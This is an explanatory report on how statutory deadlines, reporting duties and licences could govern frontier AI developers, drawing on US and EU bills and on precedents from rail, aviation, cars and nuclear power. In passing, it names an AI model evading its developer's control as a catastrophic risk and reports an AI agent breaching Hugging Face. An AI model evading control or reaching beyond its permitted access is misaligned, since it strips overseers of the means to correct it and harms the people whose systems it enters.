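# Statutory deadlines, reporting duties and revocable licences as tools for governing frontier AI developers

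## Frontier developers and the rules that bind them at the end of 2026

Statutory deadlines, reporting duties and revocable licences are legal tools that governments use to hold companies to safety measures. A statutory deadline is a time limit, set in a law or in rules made under it, for a company or its regulator to act. A reporting duty requires a company to give certain information to a regulator or the public, either on a schedule or after something has gone wrong. A revocable licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority that grants it can withdraw it if the holder breaks its conditions. Governments have used all three for decades to regulate nuclear plants, airlines, railways, banks and drug makers. They have only recently begun to apply deadlines and reporting duties to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence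 (AI) systems, and have not yet required them to hold licences.

### Who the frontier developers are

Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers and identify them mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models. More operations have generally produced more capable models, so the count is a rough guide to what a model can do before anyone has tested it. The main federal bill on the subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than that, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Operations used in later fine-tuning count toward the total.

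Two higher tiers add financial thresholds, measured over the preceding 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had gross revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had gross revenues above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists five companies that have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. This list suggests who might be in the top tier, but the two groups may not match exactly. Meta, for example, is not on the list.

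A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes less effective over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and capable models will eventually fall below it. The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to consider these efficiency gains when it reviews the thresholds every two years, but allows it only to raise them. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and EU authorities can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk, according to CSIS. A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses cost instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems whose training uses more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it had also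 earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year.

### Safety frameworks and catastrophic risk

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing the severe risks of its models. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and the pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All nine call for developers to write such a plan, assess each model's risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish the plan, with redactions if necessary.

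Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer decides in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous (its risk thresholds) and tests each model against them. It uses the results and the state of its safeguards to decide whether to release the model and whether to use it inside the company. Its plan must also explain how a third party checks this work, how the developer protects its models from theft, how it will recognise and handle a serious incident, how it ensures that its staff follow the plan, and what will prompt a revision.

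"Severe" has a legal meaning here. California's SB 53, the first of the state laws to take effect, uses the term "catastrophic risk". In the codified text at Counsel Stack, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds:

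- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human being, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition concerns a risk, the duties can apply before anyone is hurt. A model that helps defraud thousands of people of modest sums does not meet the definition, nor does one that discriminates in hiring. The EU's approach is broader and, according to CSIS, covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Some American critics want something similar. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in September that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to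 Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### One promise and three tools

Suppose a company promises to secure its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's safeguards. The company's safety commitment may be sincere, but it has no deadline. The company can put the work off for a year when a rival releases something new, or decide that its existing security is good enough.

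A legislature can set a date by which a developer's model weights must meet a stated security standard. This gives a clear test of compliance, so the legislature can attach a default consequence that applies automatically if the developer misses the deadline. Because outsiders still cannot tell whether the developer has complied, the law can also require a report every six months on its security controls and the results of outside tests, and prompt notice of any theft. The regulator can then see before the deadline if the work is falling behind.

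Any response to the slippage depends on the penalty. Fines under the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would run to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors. A single violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, which is a large sum for a company near the bottom of the top tier but tolerable for one that takes in tens of billions a year.

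If a company needs a licence to train its next model, and secure weights are a condition of that licence, the regulator can suspend the licence until the company secures them, or revoke it permanently. The company then has to prove that it complies in order to continue. But the regulator must be able to judge weight security competently, because a wrong judgement can halt a lawful business.

The FRONTIER Act would impose deadlines and reporting duties on developers but would not require them to hold revocable licences. Large developers would have to publish a framework that covers weight security within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks. Developers would have to report theft of weights as a "critical safety incident".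 Large developers would also have to register by telling the authorities that they exist and what they do, but they would not need anyone's approval. The bill would license only independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check the very large developers' safety practices.

The National AI Charter Act, proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, would introduce revocable licences modelled on the supervision of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Besides this permission for the company, each high-risk system would need its own product approval before release.

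### Why legislators turned from promises to law

For a while, governments relied mainly on voluntary promises from developers. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, but the following year governments obtained only the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 20 companies. CSIS places these commitments and a proposal from Anthropic among the lightest approaches it compared.

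The developers' poor record since then has given advocates of legislation their best argument. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that favours binding rules, claims that within two years all three leading developers retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them. At least one case is well documented. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

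The laws passed before the end of 2026 mostly require developers to do what they were already doing. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. CSIS sees this as the general pattern in the states, where bills that mirror what companies already do have become law and stricter ones have stalled. Requirements for outside evaluation were removed from both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they were signed, but Illinois kept its requirement.

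AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. ARI replies in effect that requiring developers to publish and follow their own plans is only as good as those plans, and that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring adequacy than the state laws do. Its verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's measures are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But as Trahan's office words it, the developer must retain a verifier and submit to the assessment, which is weaker than a duty to pass it.

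Companies also still make voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which nobody can enforce in court, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

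### The instruments and their status

Jonathan Tam surveyed the American rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie in late November, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The table combines his account with the record of the federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act's official history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The EU dates come from the AI Act's timetable.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
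| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Tam |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | CSIS; Tam |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual independent audits begin in 2028 | AEI; Tam |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties in force since August 2025, the Commission's power to fine since August 2026 | EU AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committees since 23 July 2026; a rewrite is under way | LegiScan |
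| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee; introduction on 23 July 2026 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A company's blueprint for federal law, without legal force | ARI |
| National AI Charter Act | A framework of 1 October 2026; no bill yet | Broadband Breakfast |
| White House accord | Voluntary; in place since 29 September 2026 | Associated Press |

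None of the American statutes in the table licenses frontier developers, and that had not changed by the start of December. Tam found that the federal proposals had yet to become law, and on 2 December Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. In June 2026, the administration restricted one Anthropic model family and asked OpenAI to hold back a release. ARI calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme, but it rested on executive action, not a licensing statute.

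### The state of play in Congress

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The incoming members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator.

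Both House bills lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants a vote before then. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would preempt state law by barring states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targeted. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would instead set a federal minimum, leaving stricter state laws in force and displacing weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not public. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues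 summarise, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That could make the bill harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and the president has so far preferred voluntary measures. There is some Republican interest, and the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. But that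 draft would also override state AI laws, and Trahan has just moved the other way on that issue.

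## Deadlines in law: their kinds, and the case for and against them

A statutory deadline has four parts: who must act, what event starts the time running, what counts as compliance, and what happens by default if the deadline is missed. The table sets these out for one provision of Californian law and three from bills before Congress.

| Provision | Who must act | What starts the clock | What counts as done | If the time runs out |
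| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, changed safety framework | A large frontier developer | A "material modification" of the framework | Publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days | A fine, if the state attorney general brings a case |
| FRONTIER Act, minimum requirements for frameworks | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Enactment | Issuing regulations within 180 days | No stated consequence |
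| AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown rule | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Enactment, then every year | Issuing a rule within 90 days | No stated consequence |
| AI Kill Switch Act, petition against an emergency order | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A company's petition | Deciding within five days | The petition fails |

California's 30-day rule is in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. The attorney general decides whether to pursue a fine.

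Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary could order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Act sets a true default consequence only for the petition, which would count as refused if the Secretary did not answer within five days, so delay would hurt the company. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, places the burden of delay on the government instead. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend them.

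A default can also keep a product off the market. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would forbid developers from deploying an advanced AI system until they complied with the bill's requirements, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Even a rich company could not absorb a ban on release the way it could absorb a fine.

### What starts the clock

The simplest deadline is a fixed date, which everyone knows in advance and which leaves little room for dispute about whether it has passed. For example, SB 53 requires state officials, from 1 January 2027, to report every year on incidents and review the law's definitions, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

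Other deadlines start with an event, so the definition of that event matters a great deal. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define the "material modification" that starts its 30-day deadline. A developer that thinks a change is minor can therefore conclude that it has no deadline to meet. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines the term as a significant change to the framework and requires the regulator to write more exact criteria. Under both texts, a company could loosen a safeguard in its framework, release a model under the looser rule and justify the change up to 30 days later. The public would still have some information, because both texts also require a report on each new model by the time of its release. Deadlines for reporting safety incidents are much shorter, and some are only hours long.

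Recurring deadlines keep a duty active after initial attention to it fades. Under SB 53, large developers must review their frameworks every year and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. A developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause but requires the regulator to agree to the new schedule.

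A deadline can also start running when a model reaches a stated capability. For example, a law might give a developer 60 days to strengthen the security of its model's weights once tests show that the model can help someone build a biological weapon. ARI's blueprint would similarly give a developer four business days to tell the government after discovering a material change in how far AI automates its research. Such deadlines follow the technology better than fixed dates do. But they start only when somebody notices the capability, and developers run most of the tests, so a company that tests late or disputes the results postpones its own deadline.

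### Deadlines for regulators

Many of the deadlines in the American bills apply to the government before they apply to any company. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days for five tasks. Three are to write regulations on the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. The other two are to set up confidential channels for reports. The office would have to publish draft regulations and consider public comments before finishing them. The office itself would also have to be set up, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates it in a single line of the definitions.

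The effect of a delay by the office depends on how the bill links one date to another. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment even if the minimum requirements did not yet exist, because the bill itself lists what a framework must contain. By contrast, the very large developers' duty to retain a verifier would take effect a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with room for a client, so it would never begin if the office never licensed one.

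The Kill Switch Act's 90-day limit is also a deadline for the government. Within that time, the Secretary would have to write a rule requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill sets no date by which companies must have this ability, so the rule would have to set one. The Secretary would have until day 180 to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so the obligation could come three months before the technical guidance.

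### The argument for dates in law

The argument for deadlines is that companies put off safety work they have promised without a date, because the work takes time and they are racing their rivals. If every company faces the same date, none loses ground by doing the work. A date also lets outsiders see which companies have missed it. Deadlines only work this way if lawmakers can specify the work in advance.

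There is good evidence for the first step. ARI's claim that the three leading developers have backslid is an advocate's summary, but Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause supports it. The pledge had been in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain dated goals. It does not treat these goals as binding, but says it will publicly grade itself against them.

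Anthropic's new goals have dates, which its old pledge lacked, but no consequence comparable to the pledge's severe default, a pause. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy under both versions, and it ended the pledge by doing so. A statutory deadline differs from both mainly because the company cannot amend it, which makes it a much bigger step than adding a date to a voluntary promise.

Anthropic's reason for the change also supports the case for a common date. Suppose two developers are level, and securing their model weights would delay each one's next model by three months. A developer that did the work alone would fall three months behind, but the two would stay level if both had to do it by the same day. However, a common date protects developers only against competitors the law covers. The FRONTIER Act's framework duty would not cover a developer that had spent less than $1 billion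 on AI, or a foreign company with no American business. A common date also gives developers no reason to finish early, since a company that does the work a year ahead still takes on the delay a year before its rivals.

Whether people can tell that a company has missed a deadline depends on what the company had to do. Anyone can check whether it has published a document, but a deadline for securing model weights also needs reports or inspections to show whether the company met it.

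The hardest demand to satisfy is that lawmakers specify the measure in advance. The Kill Switch Act comes fairly close, because it lists the actions a company must be able to carry out, and an inspector could ask for a demonstration. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy test, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, is far looser, and two competent assessors could disagree about the result for the same model. A deadline for being safe enough is harder to write than one for hiring an assessor, because nobody yet knows how to measure safety reliably.

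### What happened to the dated promises

AI companies have already tried working to a voluntary deadline. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen of them signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to state in its framework the level at which it considered a risk intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

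Several frameworks appeared only in the final week, which suggests that the deadline hurried some companies. It had less effect on what the frameworks contained. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, made a later count. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Ten of them, all but Magic and Nvidia, were among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. Ten months after the deadline, six of the original signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

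Ten out of sixteen is a respectable result for a promise that nobody could enforce, but the deadline does not explain all of it. Some companies had begun publishing these policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. METR's list also shows only which companies published, not which were on time or kept to the full terms.

xAI set itself a second deadline and missed it. In February 2025 it published only a draft framework and said that it planned to release an updated version within three months, which gave it until 10 May. TechCrunch reported that month, in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), that the day had passed with no new version. The company published one in August, about three months late. The date did what supporters of deadlines say it should, since outsiders could identify the failure within days. It did not make xAI finish on time, and no authority had the power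 to act on the delay.

### When the science is not ready

Legislators can also postpone their own deadlines. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first of these duties were to apply on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to show they complied.

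These duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, and the separate rules for developers of general-purpose models kept their own timetable. Even so, the postponement is a problem for advocates of firm dates. It gave another 16 months to companies that had waited, after others had already spent money preparing for August 2026. After a few such cases, waiting becomes the sensible choice, and the common date no longer protects the company that acts first.

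One answer to the objection is to set early dates only for work that people already know how to do. A developer can publish a plan, test its models, commission an audit and report theft of weights with today's methods. A binding level of safety can come later, once there is an agreed way to measure safety. Legislators have sometimes gone further and set dates for railway, aircraft and car technology that was not yet ready, to speed up its development.

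Lawmakers can also have a duty take effect when a standard is completed or on a set date, whichever comes first. The European Commission proposed this for its high-risk duties, but legislators chose new fixed dates instead. The FRONTIER Act's duty to retain a verifier also depends on the regulator's progress, but it has no final date. Adding one would stop the regulator from postponing the duty indefinitely, though companies might then be required to hire verifiers before any existed.

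### Paper compliance

A company facing a fixed deadline will tend to satisfy the wording of the law with the least effort, and writing a document is easier than changing how engineers work. SB 53 is vulnerable to this because it requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk. A vague description may pass if it is delivered on time, even though a serious plan delivered a week late is a violation.

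SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, and both forbid certain false or misleading statements about risk. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must describe any material departures from the framework, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These provisions make it harder for developers to publish a framework and ignore it, but they do little about frameworks that contain almost no commitments.

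ARI's blueprint addresses weak plans by giving the regulator a recurring deadline. In each cycle, the regulator would review the minimum standards that every framework must meet, and it could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the cycle before. This rule would stop a developer from weakening its framework each time a rival did. It would also lock in early mistakes if the regulator defined safety margins badly, so it relies on the regulator being competent from the first cycle.

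Heavy penalties for lateness can make paper compliance worse, since they encourage a company to declare unfinished work complete. The Kill Switch Act reduces this problem slightly by excusing trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. ARI would go further for its reports on automated research and never punish a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, so a company that is behind schedule would have less reason to hide it.

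### Deadlines and the pace of AI

Critics of fixed dates also argue that AI changes faster than any legal calendar. The usual measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows about 2.8-fold during a 180-day rulemaking and 64-fold over two years. If a model could manage 16-hour tasks when a legislature set a two-year deadline, its successors could manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, when the deadline arrived.

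Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could realistically wait about two years after enactment for its first independent judgement of whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, even if everyone met their deadlines. The regulator could take its full 180 days to write the licensing rules and license a verifier the day it finished them. The very large developers could then wait another year before retaining the verifier, which could take six months to produce its first report.

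The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would make the two-year change nearly 300-fold. At the pace of about seven months that METR measured over 2019 to 2025, it would be about 11-fold. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 1,000-hour figure extends the trend far beyond what it can reliably measure. The tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, and a model that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

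Rules also go out of date at different rates. A duty to protect model weights, or to be able to shut a model down, remains useful however capable the model becomes, although the protection may need to improve. A list of tests for dangerous abilities can go out of date within months. It makes sense to put the lasting duties in the statute and let a regulator revise the tests. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring a review of the minimum framework requirements at least once a year, but with a four-month doubling time, an eightfold change could still occur between annual reviews.

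ARI concedes that automated research could outrun its own review cycles, so it wants developers to report material changes within days and would give the government an emergency power for dangers that the standards have missed. The same trend is also a reason to have some deadline. If it held, a company that put off a safeguard for a year would by then be running models that could handle tasks eight times as long as those it had in mind when it made the promise.

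## What happened to safety deadlines in other industries

Governments have long set deadlines for safety work in other industries, and many of those deadlines have slipped. In four well-known American cases, from railways, aircraft, cars and nuclear power, the deadline was postponed or dropped before companies had done the work. In a fifth, the Food and Drug Administration worked hard to meet its deadlines for reviewing medicines, and its decisions may have suffered. People remember these cases partly because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often deadlines fail, but they are better evidence of why.

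### Automatic braking on the railways

Positive train control is equipment that slows or stops a train when its driver misses a red signal or takes a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, pressed for it for half a century. According to the NTSB (2021), the equipment would have prevented 154 of the accidents the board investigated, the first of them in 1969. Congress acted only after a commuter train hit a freight train head-on at Chatsworth, California, in September 2008, killing 25 people. A law passed the next month gave railways until 31 December 2015 to have the equipment working on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

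A railway that missed the date faced fines. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by Congress's auditor, gives the example of a $25,000 fine for wilfully failing to finish a section of track. The law made it illegal to run trains without the equipment, though it did not order late railways to close. Some railways also worried about their liability if a train crashed. In September 2015 the freight companies warned that they might refuse to carry toxic chemicals and keep passenger trains off their tracks (PBS, *Freight railroads demand Congress give them more time to improve safety*, 2015). Virginia Railway Express (2015), a commuter line near Washington, told the Senate that its owners would probably stop running trains. The harshest consequence of missing the deadline would therefore have come from the railways themselves and fallen on their customers.

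The threat was believable because hardly any railway was ready. Of the 29 that GAO interviewed, 20 expected to finish between one and five years late and three could not give a date. On 29 October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railways could get up to two more years if by then they had installed all their hardware, acquired the radio spectrum they needed and obtained approval for a new schedule. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the industry's safety regulator announced that the equipment was working on all 57,536 required route miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2020).

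Much of the delay had technical causes. GAO describes a system of more than 20 major components, many of them first-generation, which only a few suppliers could make. Each railway's equipment also had to work with the equipment of every other railway using its track. The government added further delays. In 2013 the communications regulator asked the railways to stop putting up trackside radio poles, because they had installed about 10,000 without the required reviews, and the railways said this delayed them by at least a year. The safety regulator had 13 specialists to support the whole programme, while a single railway's safety plan could run to more than 5,000 pages. The safety regulator received annual progress reports, but they lacked the detail it needed to see which railways were in trouble.

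Sumwalt (2018), in *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, told Congress that the NTSB had investigated 22 accidents since the 2008 law that positive train control could have prevented. They killed 29 people and injured more than 500. Many of these deaths, including eight in Philadelphia in May 2015, came before the original deadline, so they can't count against the extension. At least five came after that deadline. Three passengers died near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, when a train on its first regular trip over a new route entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph. The operators had opened the route without working positive train control, which the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) concluded would have stopped the train before the curve.

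The railways also had an economic case against the mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* puts the cost of installation at about $14 billion. It also cites the regulator's 2009 estimates of $850 million a year for maintenance and $90 million a year in safety benefits, so maintenance alone would cost more than nine times the benefits. That helps to explain why the industry fought for more time. It also shows that companies can meet a deadline for something that is poor value.

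### Crew alerts on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and Congress passed an aircraft safety law in response in 2020. One clause required every airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified after 27 December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, according to Fox Business' *Congress includes waiver for Boeing's new 737 MAX jets*. By default, a new model without the system could not get a certificate, so airlines could not fly it.

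As the date approached, Boeing was still waiting for certificates for two new variants, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. Other modern airliners already had such systems, but the 737's design predated the requirement, and changing its cockpit would have meant an extensive upgrade. Boeing had more than 1,000 orders for the two variants and reportedly threatened to cancel both models, according to American Machinist's *Federal Spending Bill Extends 737 MAX Deadline*. Some aviation unions warned Congress about jobs. Opponents of a waiver included families of the crash victims and the chair of the House Transportation Committee, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022).

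Congress exempted both variants in a spending law dated 29 December 2022. In return, it required Boeing to pay for two upgrades to all MAX aircraft, including those already flying: an additional source of data on the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. This went further than the original deadline, which applied only to newly certified models and would have done nothing for the MAX aircraft already in service. The deal may have cost Boeing less than it seems, though, because Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* notes that many people already expected the upgrades to reach the whole fleet.

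Airlines have three years to make the changes after the FAA certifies the MAX 10. In November 2022 a Boeing executive expected certification by early 2024. The aircraft was still uncertified in December 2025, when the FAA (2025) published its plan for enforcing the changes, so the time limit had not started to run three years after the bargain. When it runs out, the FAA will restrict the operation of any MAX without the upgrades. Grounding aircraft that airlines already use would disrupt travel far more than withholding a certificate from a new model, so this second deadline could come under more pressure than the first.

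### The 90% cut in car emissions

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from 1975 model cars to be at least 90% below 1970 levels. Carmakers had no proven way to do this yet, and Congress intended the deadline to force them to find one. They could not sell cars that failed the standards. The act's only provision for delay let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, suspend the standards for a year.

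Five manufacturers applied for a suspension, and Ruckelshaus refused. Four of them sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit ordered the EPA to reconsider but did not grant the suspension itself (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*). The court found that the agency, which had predicted that the companies could comply, had not shown that its method of prediction was reliable.

The court reached this result by comparing two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly refused more time, carmakers might be unable to sell their cars, and Judge Leventhal began his opinion by calling the car an "essential pillar" of the American economy. If the EPA wrongly granted more time, the air would stay dirtier for another year. The first mistake looked worse to the court, so it required the agency to have strong evidence for refusing. The deadline was therefore harder to defend in court because the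 default consequence of missing it was so harsh.

Ruckelshaus granted the one-year extension in April 1973 and set interim standards. By the middle of the decade, further delays had pushed the full standards back to 1978. President Ford asked Congress to keep the looser 1975–76 limits through the 1981 model year, according to a letter in the Ford Presidential Library's *Clean Air Act Amendments (2)* file. In 1977, Congress set the deadlines at 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, five and six years after the original date.

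The technology arrived much sooner. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car, to many 1975 models, the year Congress had chosen. It is hard to know how much later this would have happened without the deadline, but carmakers had called the standard unachievable, yet they were selling most of the solution on time. The rush also brought risks. Papers in the Ford Presidential Library show that within months officials worried the converters might harm health by giving off sulphuric acid mist.

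### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of certain reactors to look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. Plants that had not yet done so were to shut down and inspect by 31 December. The NRC made the request in a bulletin, and an NRC official later insisted in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that it was not a regulatory requirement. By late autumn only two plants had still not inspected, and one was Davis-Besse in Ohio.

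Missing the date carried no automatic penalty, so the NRC had to decide how to respond. Its staff drafted an order changing the plant's licence to make it stop producing power by 31 December. Travers told the commissioners in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01* that the staff intended to issue the order. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the staff agreed to let the plant run until its scheduled refuelling on 16 February 2002. On 7 March, during that shutdown, the company found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid. GAO (2004) called it the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

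The NRC's commissioners and its Inspector General disagreed bitterly about why the staff gave way. The Inspector General concluded that the staff had acted largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for the commissioners that one of the report's five findings was partly right and the others were unfair and misleading. The staff said they gave way because they had enough information to justify running the plant until February, but that information was badly incomplete, since nobody at the NRC knew about the hole.

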